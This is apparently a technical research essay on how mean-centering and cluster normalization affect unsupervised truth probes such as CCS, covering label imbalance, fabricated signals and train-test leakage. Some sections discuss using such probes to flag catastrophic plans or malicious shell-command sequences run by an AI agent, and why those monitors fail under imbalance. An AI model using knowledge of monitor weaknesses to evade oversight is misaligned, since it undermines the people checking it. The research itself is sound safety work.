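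A combination may be readable but too weak to mislead CCS. In the statements with "Alice" and "Bob", the name and the negation were visible in the first three principal components, but their combination appeared only from about the sixth component onwards. "Banana" and "Shed" are probably a stronger distraction because they come right after the answer word and the probe reads the activation at the end of the text.

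### Normalizing within clusters

If the experimenter knew which pairs contained which distractor, separate means for each distractor would solve the problem. Subtracting $a + \Delta_1$ from the pairs with the first word, and $a + \Delta_2$ from those with the second, leaves only $2y_i\,t$. Cluster normalization, the method that Laurito and colleagues propose, tries to find these groups without knowing the distractor:

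1. Average the activations of the two completions of each question, $\bar x_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\phi(x_i^+) + \phi(x_i^-)\right]$.
2. Cluster these averages with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. The smallest cluster allowed has five members.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "Yes" completions from every "Yes" completion and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the "No" completions with their own mean and standard deviation.
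4. Train CCS, or compute the top principal component, on the normalized pairs from all clusters together.

Clustering the pair averages is meant to keep centering within clusters from removing the truth signal. One completion of each pair is true and the other is false, so their truth coordinates cancel in the average, as do the coordinates of the answer words. A distractor that both completions contain remains in the average, so HDBSCAN should group the pairs by distractor, not by truth.

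This argument depends on distinguishing the truth of a completion from the right answer to the question. One completion in each pair is true and the other is false, but both share a question and therefore a right answer, which a model may well represent in both. The sentiment of a film review is the clearest case, since both completions contain the whole review. In the next table, the activations have one coordinate for the truth of the completion and one for the sentiment of the review.

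| Review and completion | (Truth, sentiment) | After per-answer normalization | After cluster normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review, "positive" (true) | (+1, +3) | (+1, +3) | (0, 0) |
| Positive review, "negative" (false) | (−1, +3) | (−1, +3) | (0, 0) |
| Negative review, "positive" (false) | (−1, −3) | (−1, −3) | (0, 0) |
| Negative review, "negative" (true) | (+1, −3) | (+1, −3) | (0, 0) |

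The pair averages are (0, +3) for the positive review and (0, −3) for the negative one. They contain no information about whether a completion is true, but clustering them separates positive reviews from negative ones. Every "positive" completion in the positive-review cluster is true, so subtracting the mean of those completions removes their truth coordinate. Clustering therefore does worse here than ordinary per-answer normalization, which preserves the truth coordinate.

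Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the pair averages containing no information about the right answer. They think this holds in practice but say it may need further investigation. Strictly, the averages can contain this information as long as the clusters don't group examples by it. If the data has a strong distractor, the clusters probably group examples by the distractor, so each contains both positive and negative reviews. Without a strong distractor, the clusters are more likely to group examples by the right answer, which may then be the most prominent thing that both completions share.

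### Results on Mistral-7B

Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, mainly on the open model Mistral-7B. They read activations at layer 24, three quarters of the way through the model. They trained the probes on 70 percent of the data and tested them on the rest. For the experiment on prompt wording, they replaced TruthfulQA with CommonClaim, a collection of true and false claims, because they found many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous. They also ran TruthfulQA, but the results varied too much between probes to support a conclusion. The accuracies below are averages over 50 fits, and "ordinary" means per-answer normalization over the whole dataset.

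| Experiment | CCS, ordinary | CCS, clustered | Top component, ordinary | Top component, clustered | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Plain wording | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Literal wording | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Professor wording | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

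Cluster normalization succeeds most clearly with the distractor words. It recovers more than half of the gap between CCS and the supervised probe, and about 70 percent of the gap for the top principal component. In plots of the pair differences, the first component separates the distractor words under ordinary normalization and the review sentiments after clustering. The interaction account predicts this change, which is good evidence that the distractor caused the low accuracy, rather than some general weakness of the probes.

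The results for Alice's opinion are harder to interpret. CCS improves by 21 points, but the top component improves by only one. Laurito and colleagues report that, with ordinary normalization, her opinion influenced only a few of the CCS probes on Mistral-7B, but most were still close to chance at classifying the review's sentiment. So removing her opinion can't be the whole reason CCS improved. In other models, her opinion often misled the probes, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had found.

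Cluster normalization made no difference to the effect of prompt wording. The instructions are identical in every pair of a dataset, so there are no groups with different distractors to find, and ordinary normalization already removes any constant shift they cause. The supervised probe reaches 0.81 with all three wordings, so the plain wording seems to make the truth signal less prominent in the activations without removing it, which harms only the unsupervised methods. These rows also provide a partial check on the pair averages, because accuracy should have dropped if the clusters had followed the right answers closely. No value changes by more than 0.01.

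Results on five other models, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, were broadly similar. Cluster normalization usually helped against distractor words at all four layers tested, and its advantage was smaller in the experiment with Alice's opinion. The exception was Phi-2, a small model, where clustering made CCS worse in that experiment. Laurito and colleagues suggest this may be because Phi-2 is less capable in general. Clusters that partly followed the sentiment of the reviews would also make CCS worse, and checking the share of positive reviews in each cluster would help distinguish the two explanations.

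There is little independent evidence on cluster normalization so far. Canavan and colleagues tried it in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), but not on all of the datasets they built to test how methods handle prominent features other than truth.

### Ordinary normalization on the test set

Laurito and colleagues used cluster normalization only for training. They normalized the test set in the ordinary way, with one mean for each answer, because they thought a probe should also work on pairs from a different dataset, which would not belong to any of the training clusters. They wanted the probe to be a direction in the model's unaltered activations.

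This choice makes the test harder, because the distractor is still present in the test data. With ordinary normalization, a probe with direction $\theta$ scores the difference within a test pair as

$$2y_i\,(\theta \cdot t) \pm \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta \cdot (\Delta_1 - \Delta_2).$$

The sign of the score matches the right answer for both distractor words only if the truth term is larger than the distractor term. Clustering removes the distractor from the training data, but a probe trained on a finite sample can still put a small weight on it by chance. The distractor was still present in the test data, so the accuracies of 0.77 and 0.81 are evidence that clustering led to a better direction. Cluster-normalizing the test set as well might have given higher accuracies.

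It also means the reported gains can't come from normalizing small clusters of test items. The training clusters are still a concern because some may contain only five pairs, too few for a reliable mean.

### An opinion that clustering cannot remove

Laurito and colleagues failed to replicate one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. The prompt in this experiment contains worked examples in which Alice answers questions about the topic of a passage. She answers correctly unless the topic is a company, when she answers incorrectly because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt never states what she thinks about the passage in question. Half of the passages were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues chose the sign of each probe using only the other passages, so that a probe that predicted Alice's answers would be wrong on nearly all company passages.

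On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes followed Alice on the company passages, while CCS still performed relatively well on the other passages. The top principal component and k-means mostly gave the correct topic. Even in the original study, the effect was limited to Chinchilla. T5-FLAN-XXL stayed accurate on both kinds of passage, and CCS on T5-11B seemed mostly to detect whether a passage was about a company.

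On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate in every condition, even with ordinary normalization, and none consistently gave Alice's wrong answers. The top principal component classified all the company passages correctly. Yet when Laurito and colleagues asked the model directly, its accuracy on company passages fell from 96 percent with the neutral examples to 39 percent with the anti-capitalist ones. They think model size is the most likely reason the probe results differed from Chinchilla's, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters and may represent Alice's view more prominently.

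Ordinary CCS did not fail here, so the experiment could not show whether clustering would repair such a failure. The derivation suggests that it would not. Let $k_i$ be −1 for company passages and +1 for all others. Alice's answer is then $k_i y_i$, the right answer with its sign reversed for companies. Suppose HDBSCAN separates the company passages perfectly. Within that cluster, each choice is still right half of the time, so $k_i y_i$ averages to zero and subtracting the cluster means does not remove it. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes interactions between a distractor and the answer word but keeps interactions between a distractor and truth. The polarity-sensitive direction of Bürger and colleagues survives centering for the same reason.

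Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to affect future unsupervised methods too, because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Burns had suggested that few features would be this consistent, so researchers could list them and identify the one that represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. If a character would answer yes to half of the questions in a group, subtracting that group's means leaves both the character's beliefs and the truth in the activations.

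## When centering erases the signal

Centering preserves the truth signal in full only when half of a group's items are true. A modest surplus of true items mainly misplaces the threshold. A large surplus can leave so little variation in truth that an unsupervised method finds some other feature. Such imbalance is normal when the aim is to catch rare events, such as one malicious program among a hundred harmless ones.

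### The truth component of a group mean

In the additive model, a group with true share $p$ has the mean $m + (2p - 1)\,t$, where $m$ is the group's offset and $t$ the truth direction. Subtracting it from an item with label $y$ gives

$$x - \mu = \bigl(y - (2p - 1)\bigr)\,t + \varepsilon.$$

Centering removes the offset. It also moves true items from +1 to $2(1 - p)$ on the truth coordinate, and false items from −1 to $-2p$. The distance between them is still 2, so the group's items are as separable as before, but zero is no longer halfway between them.

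In dataset A of the earlier example, 80 of the 100 statements are true, so centering moves the mean of the true statements to +0.4 and the mean of the false ones to −1.6. With noise of standard deviation 1, a threshold at zero correctly classifies 66 percent of the true statements and 95 percent of the false ones, or 71 percent overall. This is worse than labeling every statement true, which would be 80 percent accurate without using the activations. A threshold at −0.6, the midpoint of the two class means, classifies 84 percent of each class correctly. The threshold at zero labels 54 percent of the statements true, close to the 50 percent that would have to be true for zero to be the midpoint.

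Centering leaves the AUROC within dataset A at 0.92. But suppose A is pooled with dataset B, where only 20 percent of the statements are true. Most true statements come from A and now lie at +0.4, while most false ones come from B and lie at −0.4. The pooled AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.79, even for a probe that uses only the truth coordinate.

When a probe is trained with labels on a single group, centering changes only its threshold. Unsupervised methods are more vulnerable, because an imbalance between true and false statements reduces the variation due to truth.

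### Contrast pairs with mostly the same answer

Exactly half of the completions in a set of contrast pairs are true, but per-answer normalization splits them into a "Yes" group and a "No" group, which may not be balanced. If "Yes" is the right answer to a share $p$ of the questions, then a share $p$ of the "Yes" completions and $1 - p$ of the "No" completions are true.

Let $a$ be the difference that the answer word makes, as before. The average difference within a pair is $a + 2(2p - 1)\,t$, and subtracting it leaves

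$$2\bigl(y_i - (2p - 1)\bigr)\,t$$

plus noise, where $y_i$ is +1 if "Yes" is right and −1 if "No" is right. The variance of $y_i$ is $1 - (2p - 1)^2 = 4p(1 - p)$, so imbalance reduces the variance along the truth direction to $4p(1 - p)$ times its value in balanced data. In the table, $t$ has length 1 and the noise in each activation has a standard deviation of 1.

| "Yes" is right for | Difference if "Yes" is right | Difference if "No" is right | Truth variance, relative to balanced data | Accuracy along the truth direction |
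|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of questions | +2 | −2 | 1 | 92% |
| 80% | +0.8 | −3.2 | 0.64 | 77% |
| 90% | +0.4 | −3.6 | 0.36 | 65% |
| 99% | +0.04 | −3.96 | 0.04 | 52% |
| 100% | 0 | none | 0 | 50% |

The last column applies to a probe that already points exactly along $t$, on questions with the same imbalance. Imbalance also makes that direction harder to find. In balanced data, the top principal component follows a pair of distractor words when the difference between their interaction terms is more than four times as long as $t$. At 90/10 the difference only has to be 2.4 times as long, and at 99/1 it can be shorter than $t$.

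The factor also applies beyond contrast pairs. For any two classes, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) splits the total covariance into the within-class covariance and a term $\pi(1 - \pi)\,\delta\delta^{\top}$, where $\pi$ is the share of one class and $\delta$ is the difference between the class means. If one item in a hundred comes from the rarer class, this term is about 25 times smaller than in balanced data.

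Leaving out the normalization doesn't help, because the answer word then dominates the pair differences again. If "Yes" is always right, the answer word and truth coincide perfectly, so we can't tell from the average difference how much comes from each. Canavan and colleagues point out that in this case even a classifier trained with labels and a convex loss, such as logistic regression, could do no better than chance on normalized data. All "Yes" completions are true and all "No" completions are false, but normalization gives both groups the same mean and therefore the same average score along any direction. A convex loss, averaged over many scores, is never lower than the loss at the average score. So no direction achieves a lower loss than a probe with zero weights, which scores every completion the same.

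Small imbalances remove little of the variance along the truth direction. The fraction lost is $(2p - 1)^2$, which grows slowly at first, while the threshold shifts in proportion to $2p - 1$. At a 70/30 split, truth keeps 84 percent of its variance, but accuracy along the truth direction has already fallen from 92 to 85 percent.

### A bias in fitted truth directions

Centering can also mislead some supervised methods, even though they use labels. Bürger and colleagues subtract each dataset's plain mean before they fit the general truth direction $t_G$ and the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$, which reverses for negated statements. This procedure can produce the wrong directions if the proportion of true statements differs between datasets.

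Suppose the affirmative datasets are balanced but 90 percent of the negated statements are true. True and false negated statements lie at $+h_N$ and $-h_N$ from their offset, with $h_N = t_G - t_P$. After subtraction of the plain mean, they lie at $+0.2\,h_N$ and $-1.8\,h_N$. The least-squares estimate of $h_N$ is the average of each label times its centered activation,

$$\hat h_N = (0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 1.8)\,h_N = 0.36\,h_N,$$

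which is the factor $4p(1 - p)$ again. The estimate for affirmative statements, $\hat h_A = t_G + t_P$, is correct. The fitted general direction is half the sum of the two:

$$\hat t_G = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(t_G + t_P\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.36\,\bigl(t_G - t_P\bigr) = 0.68\,t_G + 0.32\,t_P.$$

If $t_G$ and $t_P$ have length 1 and are at right angles, the fitted direction is 25 degrees away from $t_G$. With noise of standard deviation 1, its AUROC is 0.75 on negated statements and 0.97 on affirmative ones, compared with 0.92 on both for $t_G$. A test on affirmative statements alone would therefore make the biased direction look better than $t_G$. The tilt arises because the share of true statements differs between datasets. If 90 percent of the statements in every dataset were true, both estimates would shrink by the same factor and $\hat t_G$ would still point along $t_G$.

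Fitting the offsets jointly with the directions avoids the bias. The estimate for each polarity then depends on the difference between the true and false averages within each dataset, which the offsets don't affect. Centering the labels along with the activations has the same effect. Centering the labels was optional in an earlier section, where the regression predicted labels from activations. Here the regression predicts activations from labels, so centering only one of the two changes the estimate.

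The published directions should not have this problem because the datasets behind them are balanced. The same procedure would have it on unbalanced data. Joint fitting requires no additional labels, since the method is already supervised, but it still needs enough items of the rarer class to estimate their average.

### Label imbalance in two CCS datasets

In *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (Alignment Forum, 2023), Tom Angsten and Ami Hays tested how much label imbalance CCS tolerates. They used some of the models and datasets from the original CCS study and discarded questions with one of the two answers to reach the imbalance they wanted. They skipped the rescaling step of the normalization and say that leaving this out doesn't affect performance.

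On the IMDB film reviews, accuracy and AUROC dropped considerably from about 20/80 onwards. On RTE, which asks whether one text follows from another, the decline was milder and became considerable only at about 10/90. Truth retains 64 percent of its variance at 20/80 and 36 percent at 10/90, so CCS worked reasonably well on both datasets until a large part of the signal was gone. If AUROC compares the averaged predictions for different questions, as is usual for CCS, a misplaced threshold can't lower it, so its decline would mean that CCS had found worse directions.

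Angsten and Hays also describe how normalization can reverse individual answers. Suppose the differences between "Yes" and "No" along the truth direction are +1.5, −4 and −0.5 for three questions, so that "Yes" is right only for the first. The average difference is −1, and subtracting it gives +2.5, −3 and +0.5. The third question now gets the wrong answer, although the probe's direction is perfect. A question is most at risk when its right answer is the more common one and its truth signal is weaker than average.

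Two datasets can't establish a general limit, and Angsten and Hays found CCS surprisingly robust in some cases. They worry about applications that are much further from balance. For example, a developer might ask whether each plan an AI system proposes would be catastrophic, and hope that the correct answer is almost always no.

### Math solutions and shell commands

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* examined this worry using data closer to such applications. Canavan and colleagues assumed that nobody can label the hard task of interest, but that unlabeled examples of it and labeled examples of a much easier task are available. They ran their tests on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

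The methods fall into a few families:

- Prompting methods ask the model for its answer directly, either without examples or with examples whose labels come from the model's own earlier predictions ("bootstrapped" prompting).
- Unsupervised probes use contrast pairs from the hard task. They include CCS and the top principal component, both with per-answer normalization.
- Easy-to-hard probes learn from labeled number comparisons, the "larger than" statements of Marks and Tegmark, and then score the hard task.
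- Combined methods either train one probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together, or add up the scores of many random probes or principal components. The weights in the sum come from agreement among the probes or from their AUROC on the easy task.

For comparison, they also used random probes and methods that had access to the correct labels. As in the original CCS study, they gave the fully unsupervised probes whichever sign did better, so their AUROC can't fall below 0.5. They chose the model layer where CCS performed best on the unmodified math data. Both choices favor the unsupervised probes.

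In one test of imbalance, Canavan and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, both written by a language model. They varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0 to 100 percent and measured how well each method ranked the solutions in a test set, which tests a probe's direction but not its threshold.

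When the data contained only correct solutions, CCS and the top principal component did significantly worse than with balanced data, as the theory predicts. When it contained only incorrect solutions, they did as well as with balanced data or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising, and the additive model can't account for it, because its factor $4p(1 - p)$ is zero whether all the solutions are correct or all are incorrect.

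A possible explanation is that the truth coordinate can take more than two values. Llama had to judge each solution without writing out any reasoning, and some wrong solutions are easier to recognize than others. If the activations reflect Llama's estimate of how wrong a solution is, they still vary along the truth direction when every solution is incorrect. Centering doesn't remove that variation, so CCS can use it. Correct solutions may vary less along the same direction. This explanation could account for why the direction was still recoverable, but it explains less well why some probes did better than with balanced data. Comparing the spread of correct and incorrect solutions along a supervised truth direction would test this explanation.

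The other test is closer to a real security problem. It uses Ctrl-Z, a dataset of sequences of ten shell commands that an AI agent ran while working on a system administrator's task. In the malicious sequences, the agent also downloaded a dummy malware file and ran it on the tenth step. Canavan and colleagues trained on sets in which 50, 99 or 100 percent of the sequences were safe, and again tested the ranking.

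When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the larger model exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87. This probe never trains on those sequences, so the share that are safe doesn't affect it. But it reached only 0.67 on the smaller model, where CCS reached 0.75 with balanced training data. Training on an easy task avoids the imbalance, but the probe's performance then depends on how well the truth direction transfers.

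Normalization doesn't explain all of the poor performance. Performance was already low with balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues attribute to prominent features other than truth, such as the length of the answer. Prompting methods, which don't center anything, also didn't exceed 0.75. The data also contain a possible shortcut, because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58 percent of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A probe could get some sequences right by recognizing the weaker model's commands, so even the better scores may partly reflect which model wrote them.

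### Prominent features and questions without an answer

Imbalance is most harmful when another feature competes with truth. The same study includes several tests of such competition in balanced data. In one, the model read two solutions to a GSM8K problem and judged whether the first was more correct. Canavan and colleagues made one of the two solutions, chosen at random, stand out in one of three ways.

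| Change to the prompt | Typical effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with one solution | Falls by more than 10 percentage points |
| One solution has odd punctuation | Changes by less than 5 points |
| One solution is in the past or future tense | Changes by less than 2 points |

The professor's opinion is the kind of interaction feature that per-answer normalization leaves in place. Cluster normalization worked with "Banana" and "Shed", but here it didn't appreciably improve the accuracy of CCS or the top principal component. The professor names a different number for each problem, so the pairs in which the professor favors the first solution may have too little in common to form a cluster.

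Two tests with natural data gave worse results. LIAR is a set of political claims with uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt was about whether a claim was factually correct, the predictions of every method except the ensembles of principal components agreed more with the claim's political leaning than with its accuracy. In a set of comments on news articles, every method except bootstrapped prompting identified toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was about explicitness.

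These datasets show that a clear prompt helps little if another feature is stronger. The factor $4p(1 - p)$ suggests that imbalance would make this problem worse, though the datasets don't measure its effect. Truth would lose most of its variance, while a feature split evenly among the questions would keep all of its variance.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgments, which have no correct answer. A good method should give extreme scores to the math solutions and intermediate ones to the value judgments. To measure this, they calculated how much the math scores $G$ contribute to the variance of an equal mixture with the political scores $P$:

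$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}.$$

Relative confidence is 50 percent if both sets of scores have the same distribution, and it approaches 100 percent when the political scores all lie close to the average math score. On the larger Llama model, some methods ranked the math solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 60 percent.

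Dataset offsets explain part of this failure. Some unsupervised probes had learned to distinguish math from politics, which the last term in the denominator penalizes. These probes used one pair of means for the whole mixture, and using separate means for the two sources would remove that term. But if the scores for both sources had equal variance, relative confidence would then be only 50 percent. To exceed that, a method has to give value judgments a smaller spread of scores, and subtracting a mean can't change the spread. Bootstrapped prompting failed for a different reason, because it ended up labeling all the politically liberal answers correct.

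The combined methods sometimes did better than their components, but none was reliable. Ensembles of principal components avoided political leaning on LIAR but failed on the news comments. Canavan and colleagues rescaled the members of an ensemble to equal variance so that none would dominate, but this lowered accuracy on the problems with the professor's opinion. The study covers only a selection of methods and leaves out fine-tuning, and mixing math with politics is artificial. It still makes a good case that results on balanced benchmarks overstate how well these methods would work in use. Someone without labels also couldn't notice the difference.

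### The midpoint between the classes

For a given probe direction, the repair is simple if a few labels are available. The true items of a group average $m + t$ and the false ones $m - t$, so the midpoint of the two class means is

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(m + t) + (m - t)\bigr] = m.$$

Subtracting the midpoint between the two class means, instead of the group mean, removes the offset and leaves the truth coordinates at +1 and −1 for any share $p$ of true statements strictly between 0 and 1. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) defines this midpoint for classifiers that learn from a handful of labeled examples per class. It also proves that the two class means are exact opposites when the labels are balanced and the features are centered. In that case, the group mean and the midpoint coincide.

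When the direction is already known, a few labels are enough to set a good threshold. In dataset A, a threshold set from one labeled true statement and one labeled false one would be 79 percent accurate on average, and five of each would raise this to 83 percent. The zero threshold after ordinary centering is 71 percent accurate, and the exact midpoint would be 84 percent accurate. The midpoint treats errors on both classes equally, so it isn't the most accurate threshold for a group that is mostly true. The most accurate threshold would be somewhat lower and get 89 percent right, but choosing it requires knowing $p$.

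Examples of the rarer class can be hard to find. If 80 percent of the items are true, finding five false ones requires labeling about 25 random items, but if 99 percent are true, it requires labeling about 500. For tasks that people can't judge, there may be no trustworthy labels. Labels from an easier dataset don't help, because their midpoint estimates that dataset's offset rather than the target dataset's.

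A midpoint from ten labels is also too imprecise for training CCS. With unit noise, it is off by about 0.3 in each coordinate. That matters little along one direction, but over 4,096 coordinates the errors add up to a vector of length 20, ten times the distance between the classes. If the midpoints of the "Yes" and "No" completions each have such an error, subtracting them leaves a constant difference between the two sets, which CCS could use to answer yes to every question. The midpoint is therefore better suited to setting the threshold of a finished probe.

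Balancing the training data would fix both the direction and the threshold, but it requires a label for every item kept. Canavan and colleagues suggest getting rough labels from a weak classifier, such as the model's own direct answers, and resampling by those labels. They add that prominent features and unanswerable questions could mislead this classifier too. Even without those problems, the gain may be small. If 90 percent of the items are true and the weak classifier is right for 80 percent of the items in each class, a new sample with equal numbers of items labeled true and false would still be 83 percent true. This raises the truth variance from 0.36 to 0.56 of its balanced value. If 99 percent of the items are true at the start, 98 percent are still true after resampling, and the truth variance only rises from 0.04 to 0.08.

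## When centering fabricates a signal

Centering fabricates a signal when it adds label structure (a pattern that separates true items from false ones) that was absent from the original activations. Subtracting a mean only shifts points, so the added structure must come from which items were averaged and which items were shifted. This can happen when a dataset has only one label, when sentences have no truth value, when groups are split between training and test data, or when the threshold comes from the test set.

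### A dataset of true statements only

If all 100 statements in a dataset are true, their truth coordinates are all +1, and so is the group mean. Centering moves every statement to 0, leaving only noise along the truth direction. The noise averages to zero, so a probe with its threshold at zero labels about half the statements true and half false.

An uncentered probe might score five true statements at 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, all on the true side of a threshold at 0. Their average is 4, so the centered scores are +3, +1, 0, −1 and −3. Centering leaves the ranking unchanged and only makes the probe misclassify the two lowest-scoring statements as false.

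Such a split can look meaningful. If the probe's direction also responds slightly to how well known a city is, the "true" half will contain the famous cities and the "false" half the obscure ones. A researcher might conclude that the model is less certain of facts about obscure cities. That could be correct, but the split isn't evidence for it, because centering would have produced two halves anyway. It would also split a set of questions or cooking instructions, which are neither true nor false.

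A histogram of the scores does not always reveal the problem, because a one-class dataset and a half-true dataset can both give a single peak. The half-true dataset does so when its classes are only two standard deviations apart, as they are in the examples with unit noise.

### Sentences that are neither true nor false

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) uses a dataset built with invented names, which includes the sentence "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." No language model can have learned whether this sentence is true, so let its truth coordinate be 0. Dataset A from the earlier example is 80 percent true and has a mean of +0.6 on truth, so centering with A moves the sentence to −0.6. Dataset B is 20 percent true and has a mean of −0.6, so centering with B moves it to +0.6. A probe with its threshold at zero then classifies the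 sentence as false when it is centered with A and true when it is centered with B.

With noise of standard deviation 1, the probe would label 73 percent of the nonsense sentences in A false, and 27 percent of those in B. On the truth coordinate, centering raises the AUROC between B's nonsense and A's from 0.5 to 0.80. It would look as if the model represented invented facts about B's subject as more likely to be true than those about A's.

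There is a close parallel in genomics, where laboratories process tissue samples in batches. Differences in reagents or equipment shift all the measurements in a batch, much as a dataset's offset shifts its activations. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, simulated one gene in three study groups spread unevenly over two batches. Two groups had the same true average and the third had a lower one. After they subtracted each batch's mean, all three groups appeared to differ significantly. The third group lowers the mean of whichever batch contains more of it, so centering raises the other samples in that batch.

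The calculation for the invented city assumes that true, neither and false lie in that order on one axis. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this assumption on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their three datasets cover the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The city dataset has 2,768 true statements, 2,732 false ones and 1,752 with invented names. About half of each kind are negated.

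They first trained ordinary probes on true and false statements, including a mean-difference probe and the TTPD classifier of Bürger and colleagues. A calibration step let each probe abstain, which counted as "neither". But the probes often confidently labeled the nonsense statements true or false. So in real models, such statements don't reliably sit near the midpoint, and a probe can misjudge them even without centering. With centering, the probe's judgment also depends on the rest of the dataset.

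Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also trained three-class probes, which did substantially better. Each of these probes has one direction that separates true statements from everything else and another that separates false statements from everything else. They argue that these two directions should have a cosine similarity of −1 if truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single axis. The directions were less opposed than that. Their effective rank, which is 1 for two vectors on one line and 2 for two at right angles, was 1.73 for a support vector machine and 1.93 for sAwMIL, the paper's new method.

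This is good evidence that three classes need more than one axis, but weaker evidence that truth and falsehood are not opposites. Suppose true statements lie at (+1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and nonsense at (0, $h$), where the second coordinate might register unfamiliar names. Truth and falsehood are exactly opposite here. The mean of the true statements minus the mean of the other two classes is $(1.5, -h/2)$, and the corresponding direction for false statements is $(-1.5, -h/2)$. Their cosine is

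$$\frac{h^2/4 - 2.25}{h^2/4 + 2.25},$$

which is −0.8 for $h = 1$ and 0 for $h = 3$. Both directions have to point away from the nonsense, and that gives them a shared component. sAwMIL adds another possible source of overlap, because it also trains both directions to reject the words before the end of a statement, such as "The city of Riga is in".

If nonsense lies off the truth axis, a probe could detect it from the second coordinate. A probe that uses only the truth direction still has to classify it as true or false, and after centering, that classification depends on the share of true statements in the dataset.

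### Pairs split between training and test data

Every city in Marks and Tegmark's dataset appears in two statements, one true and one false. Subtracting the mean activation of each city's two statements would thoroughly remove information about the city. But if a random split then puts one of the statements in the training data and the other in the test data, a probe can score far above chance even when the activations are pure noise.

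Let there be $n$ pairs, each with one item labeled true, $x_k^+$, and one labeled false, $x_k^-$. Every activation consists of $D$ independent noise coordinates with standard deviation 1, so there is nothing to find. Centering within the pair turns the two items into mirror images:

$$x_k^+ \to u_k, \qquad x_k^- \to -u_k, \qquad u_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x_k^+ - x_k^-\right).$$

Now hold out the true item of the first pair and train a difference-of-means probe on everything else. The remaining true items are $u_2, \dots, u_n$, and the false ones are $-u_1, \dots, -u_n$. The probe's direction is

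$$w = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=2}^{n} u_k + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} u_k,$$

and the held-out item's score is

$$w \cdot u_1 = \frac{|u_1|^2}{n} + \left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n-1}\right)\sum_{k=2}^{n} u_k \cdot u_1.$$

The first term comes from the partner left in the training data. It is always positive, so it pushes the held-out item towards the correct label. The second term is noise that averages to zero.

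Each coordinate of $u_1$ has variance one half, so $|u_1|^2$ is close to $D/2$ and the first term is close to $D/(2n)$. The second term has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{D/n}$. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution, the expected accuracy is therefore

$$\Phi\left(\frac{D/(2n)}{\sqrt{D/n}}\right) = \Phi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{D/n}\right).$$

For 100 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, the push from the partner is 20.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 6.4. The ratio is 3.2, which gives an accuracy of 99.9 percent. The same calculation applies to false items, with the signs reversed.

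| Pairs of pure noise, 4,096 dimensions | Expected accuracy, single items held out |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9% |
| 500 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

Adding data helps only slowly, because the number of pairs must be large relative to the number of dimensions. An ordinary random split gives a slightly less extreme result than holding out one item at a time. If training uses 80 percent of the items from 100 pairs, about 80 percent of the test items have their partner in the training set, and the expected accuracy is about 90 percent.

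When both members of a pair have the same label, the error reverses. The centered items are still $u_k$ and $-u_k$, but now both belong to one class and cancel in its mean. If the true item $u_1$ is held out, only its partner $-u_1$ is left uncancelled. The direction is a positive multiple of $-u_1$, so the held-out item gets a negative score and the probe labels it false. Every held-out item is misclassified in this way, so the accuracy is exactly 0 percent for any number of pairs or dimensions.

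This argument applies to groups of any size. If all the items in a group share a label, the remaining items sum to minus the held-out one after centering, so holding out one item at a time gives 0 percent accuracy. Large balanced groups are much safer. With two datasets of 100 noise items, each half true and half false, the expected accuracy is about 51 percent.

Holding out whole pairs removes the error. If both members of the first pair leave the training data, the direction becomes

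$$w = \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k=2}^{n} u_k,$$

which is independent of $u_1$, and the expected accuracy for pairs of opposite label is 50 percent. With pairs of equal label, both class means are zero and the probe has no direction at all, which is the right outcome for noise. The two members of a held-out pair of opposite label are always both right or both wrong. Twenty test pairs are therefore worth 20 coin tosses, with a standard error of 11 percentage points, and not the 8 points that 40 independent items would give.

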